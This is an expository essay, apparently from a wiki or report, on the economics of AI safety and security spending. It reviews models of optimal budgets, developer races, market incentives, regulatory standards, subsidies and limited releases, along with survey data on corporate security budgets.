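Under Gordon and Loeb's second function, with the same α, the company's own best budget hardly changes, at $25.9 million, but society's falls to $54.5 million. Even a developer that knew exactly how much to spend for its own protection couldn't tell from that figure whether society needed it to spend twice or five times as much.

When protection is all-or-nothing, counting harm to outsiders may change the budget completely or not at all. In the earlier example, the developer must secure both of its computer systems to get any benefit, and doing so would lower its own expected loss by $90 million. If the work costs $40 million, the developer should do it even without considering outsiders. If the work costs $200 million, the developer will refuse, although society would save $900 million.

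Companies seem to ignore harm to outsiders when they set security budgets. Gordon and colleagues interviewed executives responsible for these budgets and found "little, if any, consideration given to externalities". They also studied four companies that had suffered major breaches, including Target and JPMorgan Chase, and concluded that such breaches usually do little long-term financial damage. This evidence is about a decade old and comes from ordinary companies, so an AI developer with a public-benefit charter may behave differently. But it would still have to estimate outsiders' losses, and the companies surveyed had trouble estimating even their own. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) uses legal cases to get a rough size for such losses, but this method can't help with a kind of harm that has never reached a court.

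### Putting a price on extinction

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, addresses the catastrophic losses that Gordon and Loeb left out. Jones, a Stanford economist, imagines a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. The person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

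s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

The left side is safety spending relative to consumption. On the right, η measures how effective spending is, as the percentage by which the risk, δ, falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of current consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, and average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so V is about 180.

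For a lower bound, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction and an η of 0.01, which means spending 1% more would lower the risk from 1% to 0.9999%. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. For the whole United States, that is roughly $560 billion a year.

This calculation treats η as fixed, although it changes with the amount spent. For his main results, Jones therefore specifies how spending lowers the risk. His function can be written as

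δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)]

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. In his baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

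Jones then varies one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
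| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

A higher risk or a higher value of life always raises the budget. If spending becomes more effective, the budget can rise or fall, as in the Gordon–Loeb model.

The main results range from 5.9% to 29.5% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of runs. In the other third it was nearly always zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it.

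The 8.1% average is a weak basis for a budget because each simulation finds the best spending for someone who already knows the risk and how well the money will work. A real government has to choose one budget without knowing either, and the best choice under that uncertainty may differ from the average across 10 million simulations. In public, Jones has asked for less than the average. In his August 2025 slides, he calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. He also said in an interview for Stanford's business school that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026).

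### From a society's budget to a company's

Jones calculates a budget for a whole society, covering anything that lowers the risk, whether a developer, a university or a government does the work. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on the paper, points out that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. Developers could hardly pay for it alone, because 1% of US GDP is more than four times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

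To set its budget using Jones's model, a developer would need to know how much its own next dollar lowers the risk to everyone. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari rearranges Jones's condition to make it easier to apply. If a life is worth $10 million, people should keep spending as long as another dollar from each of them lowers the risk of extinction by at least one in ten million. A dollar from each of 340 million Americans is $340 million, so a developer should go ahead with a $1 billion safety project if it lowers the risk by at least about three in ten million, even if only American lives count.

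Shareholders would benefit much less. Investors valued Anthropic at a little over $1.4 trillion when it sold its shares, so lowering the chance of losing the whole company by three in ten million is worth about $400,000 to shareholders, while the project costs $1 billion. The social loss here is about 2,400 times the private loss, compared with ten times in the worked example.

Many serious safety projects might meet that standard, but nobody can measure a change of three in ten million, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. The developer also needs to know what other developers would do. Holding back may reduce risk very little if a rival builds an equally dangerous model six months later, while research it publishes could make the rival's models safer too.

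A more practical approach is to ask how much a given sacrifice would improve safety. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require developers to use a set percentage of their computing power for safety research and another set percentage for outside customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a single developer might divide its computing power during an 18-month period of very fast AI progress. The developer starts with 50% in capability research (making models more powerful), 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers.

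In Gan's main case, a regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value they would have received over the period. If capability research keeps its half, accepting that loss can raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%. With more of the safety work also done early, when what it teaches can protect against more of the later danger, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. An initial chance of 25% falls to 14%.

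These probabilities come from a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. The effectiveness assigned to safety research is based on a judgment that a one-year pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The 11.5% sacrifice is also an assumption, and at these probabilities almost any reasonable value of life would justify a much larger sacrifice.

### What more money could buy

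All these budgets could be too high if good researchers or good projects are scarce. In the model Jones uses, the best budget falls to zero if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline. Lashkari notes that economic shutdowns during the Covid-19 pandemic had fairly clear costs and effects, but that it is less clear what an investment in AI safety would consist of. The August 2025 slides also leave open which strategies would work.

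Spending 1% of US GDP on safety would be about 250 to 440 times the wiki's estimate of worldwide safety spending. No field could use that much money well within a year or two. Jones's model leaves out hiring and training, so it can't be used to work out how fast a budget should grow.

A shortage of safety researchers is a better argument for increasing safety spending gradually than for keeping it at the current level. Some safety work also needs chips more than people, such as monitoring an AI system in use or repeating an experiment on a larger one. Gan's model assumes that even computing power for safety has steeply diminishing returns. Half of the safety learning in the model needs no dedicated computing power, for example because it comes from studying AI systems already in use, and doubling the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only a fifth.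 The extra computing power is still valuable because the potential loss is so large.

### Disputed risks

The size of the risk affects the best budget even more than the effectiveness of spending does. If Jones's other baseline values are unchanged, his equation gives a best budget of zero when the initial risk is below about 0.24%, and about 33% of GDP when the risk is 5%. Informed people's estimates of the risk span that range.

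The 5% figure comes from a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari lists reasons for caution, including overconfidence and the effect of a question's wording, and quotes a former president of a leading association of AI researchers who complained that many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic objection that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

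Jones partly answers this by using a baseline risk of 1%, far below the survey's median. A critic who rejects the survey's numbers could still accept his conclusion that some spending is worthwhile. To reject that conclusion, the critic would have to think that the risk is several times smaller than 1% or that the available remedies are nearly useless. The amount remains unsettled, and Lashkari suggests modelling spending as a series of decisions, because society will learn about the danger as it adopts the technology.

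The value of life is open to dispute as well. Chevalier uses US spending on asteroid defence to estimate what Americans implicitly pay to avoid extinction. That spending, generously estimated, was $3 billion, and by her rough calculation it lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 12 in a million. This implies a value of about $750,000 per American life. Jones's model uses $7.5 million, ten times as much, after adjusting for people being ten years older when the danger arrives. With her figure, his baseline budget would be zero.

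But actual spending may be a poor guide to what people want. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority and only 9% opposed it. She suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small risks, and that countries may free-ride on one another's efforts. Either would mean that governments spend too little on asteroids as well. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks, even without special concern for the distant future.

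### The cost of delay

If AI cures diseases, safety work that slows its development will also delay those cures, and people will die whom an earlier system would have saved. Neither a safety budget nor Jones's calculation includes these deaths. In earlier work, summarised in his August 2025 slides, Jones calculates what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. He finds that people who gain little from additional wealth should accept a risk of 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even they should accept about 25%, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as dying from AI.

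Delay can also increase the danger. Gan separates the risk from training a more powerful model from the risk that builds up each month a dangerous model is in use. Slower development gives safety researchers more time but also adds months of exposure.

However, developers can devote more computing power to safety work without delaying capability research much. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power for capability research lengthens the 18-month period by only about four months, because research speed falls by less than half and the stock of chips keeps growing. Taking the chips from customers instead causes no delay. The better source depends on how many of the research chips could serve customers once capability research is finished. If customers can use all of them, taking chips from customers lowers the risk about a third more than taking them from capability research, for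 the same loss of service. If customers can use none of them, it lowers the risk about a quarter less.

### Whether developers already spend enough

The case for current spending starts from the safety work developers already do for commercial reasons. Lashkari asks whether developers' private decisions are inefficient, and Jones's model can't be used to answer this because it doesn't include companies. Lashkari also put total AI investment at about 1% of US GDP and spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%. By those figures, Jones wants society to spend as much on AI safety as it was then investing in AI.

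These points make a reasonable case against jumping to 1% of GDP. They may also show that spending on ordinary failures is about right, but they don't show that spending on catastrophic risks is. Current spending is enough only if another $1 billion would lower the chance of extinction by less than three in ten million, or three in a million at Chevalier's lower value of life. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can believe that, but it is much harder for a company that warns its investors of existential risks and says its safety research is useful.

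### A third of the research budget

Some researchers have proposed simple rules that avoid estimating these probabilities. In 2024 Bengio and co-authors, including leading AI scientists, called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to Gan. This minimum depends on the size of a developer's research budget, regardless of the danger. It is unrelated to the 37% in the Gordon–Loeb model, which is a maximum share of expected loss.

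Anthropic seems to devote far less than a third of its research computing to safety. Gan reports that safety took about 6% of the company's research computing in one week of 2026, and that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of its computing costs. If all the rest counts as research and that week was typical, safety research used at least $330 million of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. A third of research computing would have been at least $1.8 billion. Doubling the $330 million to cover a full year gives $660 million, which is already close to the wiki's minimum of $700 million for the whole world, so the wiki's range is probably too low for 2026.

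Gan's equations can be used to estimate roughly what a developer would give up by following the rule. Moving chips from capability research to safety until safety made up a third of all research would raise safety's share of total computing power from 5% to 18.3% and lengthen the 18-month period by 1.8 months. If the chips came from customers instead, capability research would keep its half of total computing power, so safety would need 25%, and customers would lose about a quarter of the value they receive during the period. Either sacrifice would be large, but the developer could still build the same models.

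A fixed share is easy to state and grows automatically with the company. Gan finds that committing to a constant share before knowing how well safety research works loses little, unless the research also makes models more capable. Safety research often does make models more capable, as training from human feedback has, so a developer can easily meet the target by relabelling work it wanted to do anyway. A constant share also gives up some of the advantage of working early.

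The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes that regulators specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power from that research into safety work or into serving customers. This would avoid large costs while the risks are small, but the safety work would start late, and projects that take two years to produce results may not be ready when the developer crosses the threshold. Spending a modest minimum share of the research budget on safety from the start, and more at set thresholds, would give researchers time to prepare without committing every developer to spending a third now.

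## Does competition raise or lower safety spending?

A developer may lose customers to a rival that releases first if it spends time on safety, or to a rival with a better product if it neglects safety. Economists have modelled both situations, and their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about whether safety work helps a company compete.

### Races to build the first powerful system

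*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

If a team wins the race without a disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, so the race is winner-takes-all.

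Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n, so it costs x/n. The two balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. More rivals mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

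If everyone's capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with (1 − e) × s for losing. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, the highest at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking. In a winner-takes-all race (e = 1) with a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

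Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks. When capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5, with e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak, risk-taking team rarely beats four others. The title finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which used human participants, also suggests that those who are behind pose the greater risk.

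Reducing the winner's prize can make a race safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack model a race in which developers agree that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. In one example, two developers in a winner-takes-all race know each other's capabilities and pledge half the prize. If they regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. Each developer's expected payoff also rises by two thirds, so both have a reason to sign, provided they trust each other to pay.

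Armstrong and colleagues treat safety purely as a handicap. In their model, more safety always lowers a team's score, and no team sells anything before the race ends. Today's developers earn billions from customers while they race, and some of those customers care whether the product works safely.

### When cheaper computing power makes AI less safe

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, allow the conflict between safety and performance to be strong, weak or absent. Developers buy computing power and divide it between the two:

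p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, and Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of computing power used for performance and safety. Safety, s, is the odds against a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure productivity, while α and β measure how quickly extra computing power helps (they are unrelated to the Gordon–Loeb parameters). A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

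The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder it is to make a better-performing system safe. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles both kinds of computing power multiplies its safety by 2^(0.5 − 0.75), or about 0.84. Its system becomes more dangerous even though it has doubled its safety spending. When developers are identical, cheaper computing power lowers safety whenever θ is above α/β.

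Jensen and colleagues also consider a government that sells computing power at half price to one of two developers. The more careful developer is the one that believes safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one developer is far more careful than the other, subsidising the careful one is better than subsidising its rival. But if it is only slightly more careful, subsidising it often makes a disaster more likely.

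They explain a similar result for a developer that is careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does. When the careful developer gets cheaper computing power, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful developer may be unable to make up for that cut. Subsidising the less careful developer can be safer, because it relieves the pressure on the developer most inclined to cut safety. A huge subsidy to either one avoids the problem, because the other can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety.

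Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of values but didn't prove these results in general. They also assume that a developer wants performance only in order to win. A company that earns more from a better model even without a rival might spend a huge subsidy on performance rather than safety. Still, the result is a good reason for a government to ask how rivals would respond before it backs the developer with the best reputation.

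### Rivals that can respond to each other

In both of these race models, developers make one choice and cannot change it later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two profit-seeking companies change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. When the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

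Suppose racing at top speed would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half that speed. If the companies slow down to match it, they give up 10 percentage points of annual profit growth. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk doesn't depend on how far the companies are ahead of safety knowledge, slowing down together pays better once the risk from racing exceeds about 10% a year.

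Competing companies won't necessarily slow down. A company level with its rival gains no safety by pausing alone, because the rival keeps advancing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate risks, either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, so safety research that everyone can use may also reduce the pressure to race.

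*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a race with little reward for coming second. In such a race, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a developer waits or deploys. A developer that expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway faces the same catastrophe either way, so it has reason to try to win. Greater danger encourages a developer to wait only if its waiting makes the rival wait too.

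The same difference explains a disagreement about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because they mostly use knowledge of a close rival to decide when to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy is harmful because a company that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break a tacit truce. The second model seems closer to today's industry, where a few developers watch each other for years and can change course.

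### One supplier and many competing customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, sets aside the race and studies an ordinary market. One developer supplies a model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking costs the agency money or reputation. Events follow in four stages:

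1. The supplier decides how much safety data to collect, for example conversations that teach the model to refuse requests for unqualified advice.
2. Each agency bargains with the supplier over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much more safety data to collect for its own version.
4. The agencies compete by deciding how much to sell.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

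a + b/n^β

where n is the total amount of useful safety data behind its version. The cost a remains even with perfect training, b is the accident cost that more data could reduce, and β is how quickly data reduces it. The second term has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's first breach probability function, with data in place of dollars, so the agency follows the same stopping rule.

Competition leads agencies to collect more safety data than would maximise their combined profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. Much of that business only moves from one agency to another, so the saving is worth more to the agency than to the industry as a whole.

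The size of the effect depends on how similar their services are. Suppose they are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical) and β is 1. The formulas then give these safety levels, measured by the amount of useful data behind each agency's version:

| | Two agencies | Five agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Level that competition produces | 100 | 80 |
| Best for industry profit | 77 | 42 |
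| Best for industry profit and consumers' gains from the service | 107 | 73 |

Five agencies reach almost twice the level that is best for industry profit. But each is less safe than it would be with only one rival, because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of the data. So competition can raise safety above what the industry would choose collectively, even though adding more competitors lowers it. The last row leaves out harm to consumers that the agencies don't pay for, so 73 isn't necessarily the best level for society.

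The supplier, by contrast, collects too little safety data, because the data helps every agency at once but the supplier earns only part of the benefit through higher fees. Suppose it gets half of the gain from each negotiation, and four times as much data is only twice as useful to the agencies. If the agencies pay a flat subscription, the supplier collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. If they pay by the amount of text processed, as many buyers of AI do, it collects only about an eighth for the five agencies in the table.

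In this example, each agency wants a safety level of 100, so if the supplier provides 20 instead of 40, each agency makes up the difference by collecting another 20 itself. The finished products are just as safe, but all five agencies have paid for work that the supplier could have done once. Together they would be willing to pay the supplier to do more, but they don't reach that deal because they negotiate fees separately.

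Tsoy states that the model covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more data, and excludes catastrophes. The model also assumes that the agencies are alike and that AI doesn't let one drive the others out of business. The main version has a single supplier, so it can't by itself show how rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google affects their safety budgets.

Dividing the same customers between several suppliers should weaken each one's reason to invest in safety, because a supplier's return on safety data grows with the number of customers it serves. Tsoy's suggestion that several suppliers would charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety therefore seems too optimistic.

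### Whether safety helps a company compete

These models differ mainly in what happens to a company that becomes a little safer. Its score falls in Armstrong and colleagues' race, whereas in Tsoy's market its costs fall and it wins business. Jensen and colleagues' θ covers both possibilities, since a negative value means better performance makes safety easier. They suggest self-driving cars as an example, because few people would buy one that performed well but crashed.

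Safety spending also depends on who bears the loss from an accident. In Tsoy's model, agencies bear the losses from their own accidents. If strangers bore the whole loss instead, b would be zero for the agency and it would collect no safety data, however fierce the competition. But making a company bear the loss isn't always enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the winner loses everything if there is a disaster, but teams still cut corners when coming second is almost as bad.

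Both kinds of model can apply to the same AI developer, because customers notice everyday failures but not skipped tests for catastrophic risks. Competition therefore seems likely to raise spending on reliability and lower spending on preventing catastrophes. A developer's total safety budget could grow even if it spends less on protecting outsiders.

### Minimum standards

If competition discourages some safety work, a government could require a minimum level of safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, every team could gain from this. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows its own or the other's capability, and μ and e both equal 1. Each team then chooses a safety level of 0.5. A rule that made both choose 0.9 would leave their chances of winning unchanged and raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.45. The rule has to cover both teams, because a team outside it could win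 by being less safe.

Safety standards are more complicated when one company builds a model and another adapts it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a supplier and a single customer that share the revenue from a product. Revenue is proportional to the product's final safety. The supplier's cost is the square of the safety it provides, and the customer's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

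If a supplier and its customer split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each provides 0.25 of safety, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator then requires the customer's finished product to reach 0.38, the supplier responds by providing nothing, even though the product was already safer than the rule requires.

| | No standard | Customer must reach 0.38 | Supplier must reach 0.5 and customer 1.0 |
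|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's contribution | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| Supplier's profit | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.250 |
| Customer's profit | 0.188 | 0.046 | 0.250 |

Without the standard, the customer adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so if the supplier did nothing, the product would end up at 0.25 and the supplier's revenue would halve. With the standard, the customer must make up most of the difference, so the supplier can save its costs by doing nothing and lose much less revenue.

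With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the customer backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both companies a share, some standard backfires. A standard at or above the unregulated level of safety can't backfire.

The last column shows why companies might ask for regulation. Both would profit if both invested more in safety, but a company that spends first can't trust the other to follow. Standards that bind both companies make their commitments to invest credible, and raising both standards modestly leaves each company better off.

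Tsoy's model has no such backfire, largely because its customers, which are agencies, pay the same price for each additional piece of data. Each agency therefore aims for a fixed total and replaces whatever the supplier leaves out, so a standard below that total has no effect. Tsoy's supplier also invests before it negotiates its fee, so the agencies will pay it less if it invests less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their shares before either invests.

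The better economic model depends on whether customers can repair what the supplier neglected. A travel agency can improve an AI model's answers about cancellations by collecting more example questions. A hospital would find it much harder to remove a tendency to deceive that the AI model acquired in its original training, and the cost would probably rise steeply, as in Laufer and colleagues' economic model. A regulator worried about such flaws should therefore set a standard for the supplier as well.

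A standard for the supplier alone can also fail to make products safer. If Tsoy's agencies want a total of 100, requiring the supplier to provide 40 instead of 20 lets each agency collect 20 less, which can save the industry money but leaves the total unchanged. Only a supplier standard above 100 would make the products safer, and a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy assumes that well-designed audits and sufficiently large fines enforce every standard perfectly. Auditors can count a travel chatbot's accidents, but they have no comparable record for catastrophes that haven't happened.

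### Subsidies and tax credits

A subsidy avoids the risk of driving companies away, but taxpayers must fund it. In Tsoy's model, paying part of the agencies' data costs raises safety as long as they are still collecting data. Once the supplier does so much that the agencies have stopped collecting data, only a subsidy to the supplier raises safety.

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would give companies a 25% tax credit for research on AI safety and security. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on this research than it did the previous year, publish its findings, with exceptions for security, and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of more capable models. The credit would expire after ten years.

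In the earlier example of model theft, the best security budget was $24.7 million for the developer and $121.4 million for society. A 25% credit lowers the price of a dollar of security to 75 cents, which raises the developer's best budget to $31.6 million. That closes only about 7% of the gap. Because outsiders bear 90% of the loss, the government would have to pay 90% of the security cost to close the gap.

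The cost to taxpayers depends on what the credit covers. If it applies to the whole budget, the government pays $7.9 million to get $6.9 million of extra security, and the developer spends about $1 million less of its own money than before. The developer could use that money to make its models more capable. If the credit applies only to the increase over the previous year, the same extra security costs the government $1.7 million in the first year.

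Jensen and colleagues' warning about subsidies applies less to this credit than to cheap computing power, because a company has to spend the money on safety to qualify. But ARI includes work on privacy, bias and collaboration between people and AI, so the credit has the same relabelling problem as a fixed share of the research budget.

Because the threshold is last year's spending, a developer that increases its safety budget this year also makes it harder to qualify next year. It could do better by alternating between $20 million and $30 million, qualifying every second year without any lasting increase. Basing the threshold on average spending over several years would make this less attractive. The credit would also do little for a company with no tax to pay, unless the government paid the credit in cash.

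The publication rule may be the most valuable part of the proposal. A developer has little reason to pay for research that mainly makes its rivals' models safer, even though society benefits. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes it easier for companies to hold back, so published research could help even if the developer that published it gained no advantage. Developers would still be reluctant to publish a method that also improved performance.

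### Limited releases

A developer can also learn about a model's dangers by releasing it to a small group first. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos in April 2026. A limited release is a form of safety spending because the developer gives up sales in the meantime. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) calculates how large the limited release should be.

In the model, a developer chooses how many people can use its system during a first test period. More users make the test more likely to reveal the danger, but also increase the harm during the test. In the second period, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

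When the risk is uncertain enough to make testing worthwhile, the developer tests on more people than is best for society, because it ignores most of the harm to others and underestimates the danger. Suppose quadrupling the number of users doubles the chance of learning the risk, and the ratio of the test's value to its harm is half as large for society as the developer believes. The best test for society then has a quarter as many users as the developer would choose.

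Charging a developer for the harm its system causes would keep it from releasing the system too widely if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it still releases too widely. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can do better by first deciding whether the system needs a limited test, then using the results to approve or reject a full release. This works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes about the risk.

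The result depends on judging social welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same procedure will keep systems from people who would benefit from them. The result also depends on being able to withdraw a system before it does lasting damage, which may be impossible if someone steals a copy during the test.

Guerreiro and colleagues consider only one developer, so it never loses customers by waiting. If a rival were ready to release a similar model, the developer would have a reason to shorten or skip the test. A regulator could reduce that pressure by requiring both companies to test, but a rival outside its jurisdiction could still release first.

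## Do companies cut safety and security spending when money is short?

Evidence from factories and airlines suggests that companies neglect safety when their finances worsen. The effect is moderate, with injuries usually about 5% to 15% higher at companies under financial pressure. The effect of recessions is harder to interpret, because they strain many companies at once and reduce the amount of dangerous work. Corporate security budgets, the closest regularly surveyed equivalent to an AI developer's safety budget, have mostly kept growing in recent years when money was short, though more slowly.

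### What security chiefs report

IANS, a US cybersecurity advisory firm, has surveyed corporate security chiefs about their budgets every year since 2020, recently with the recruitment firm Artico Search. Its *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) is based on answers from 587 security chiefs, 88% of them in the United States.

| Year | Average budget growth | Companies raising budget | Flat | Cutting | Security's share of IT spending |
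|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16% | 65% | 26% | 9% | 9.9% |
| 2022 | 17% | 78% | 18% | 4% | 9.9% |
| 2023 | 6% | 63% | 28% | 9% | 11.6% |
| 2024 | 8% | 62% | 26% | 12% | 11.9% |
| 2025 | 4% | 47% | 39% | 14% | 10.9% |

Average security budgets kept growing after 2022, but much more slowly. A company whose budget followed these averages would have spent 62% more in 2025 than in 2020, while US consumer prices rose by about a quarter. Even in 2025, only about one company in seven spent less on security than the year before.

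A flat budget buys a little less each year as prices rise, so more than half of the companies could probably buy less in 2025 than the year before. Budgets still grew 4% overall because some companies raised theirs a lot. If the companies that made cuts reduced their budgets by 10%, those that raised them must have added about 11.5% to produce that growth.

Hiring also slowed, with security teams growing by 31% in 2022 but by 7% in 2025. In 2025, only 11% of security chiefs said they had enough staff. Security chiefs told IANS that staff shortages had delayed some security projects and ended others.

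The 2026 edition, based on 500 security executives, had similar results. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that median budget growth was zero and that 55% of companies kept their budgets flat or cut them. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (David Jones, 2026) reported average growth of 5%. Both figures can be right, because large increases at a minority of companies can raise the average without changing the median.

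IANS and Artico concluded in that edition that a company's owners determine its appetite for security spending, while its financial performance determines "whether it currently has the resources to act on that appetite". Among companies backed by venture capital, 71% raised their security budgets, most often by more than 10%, while 52% of listed companies raised theirs. Many venture-backed companies lose money, so a loss alone doesn't seem to make a company cut security if investors keep supplying cash.

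### Security compared with other IT spending

Security spending has sometimes held up better than other IT spending when money was short. Its share of IT spending rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, with the biggest jump in 2023, even though growth in security budgets fell from 17% to 6% that year. According to TechTarget's *Cybersecurity budgets lose momentum in uncertain economy*, the survey's researchers thought this was partly because companies were making bigger cuts elsewhere in IT.

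Security's share of IT budgets then fell to 10.9% in 2025, which IANS attributes to a rebound in IT spending on AI and cloud computing. If the averages described a single company, its security budget would have grown by 4% and its IT budget by about 13.5%. Growth of 13.5% seems high for IT as a whole, so part of the drop may come from a change in which companies answered the survey. Under either explanation, the lower share is poor evidence that companies cut security spending.

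Security budgets also grew more slowly at large companies. In IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), 355 security chiefs at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue reported that their budgets grew by an average of 5% in 2025, down from 8% in 2024. Their companies' IT budgets kept growing, and a disproportionate share of the new money went to AI and other infrastructure.

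In these few years, security's share of IT budgets rose when those budgets were tight and fell when they grew rapidly. The share of an AI developer's spending that goes to safety could follow the same pattern, falling fastest when the company has plenty of money and is spending nearly all of it on other things.

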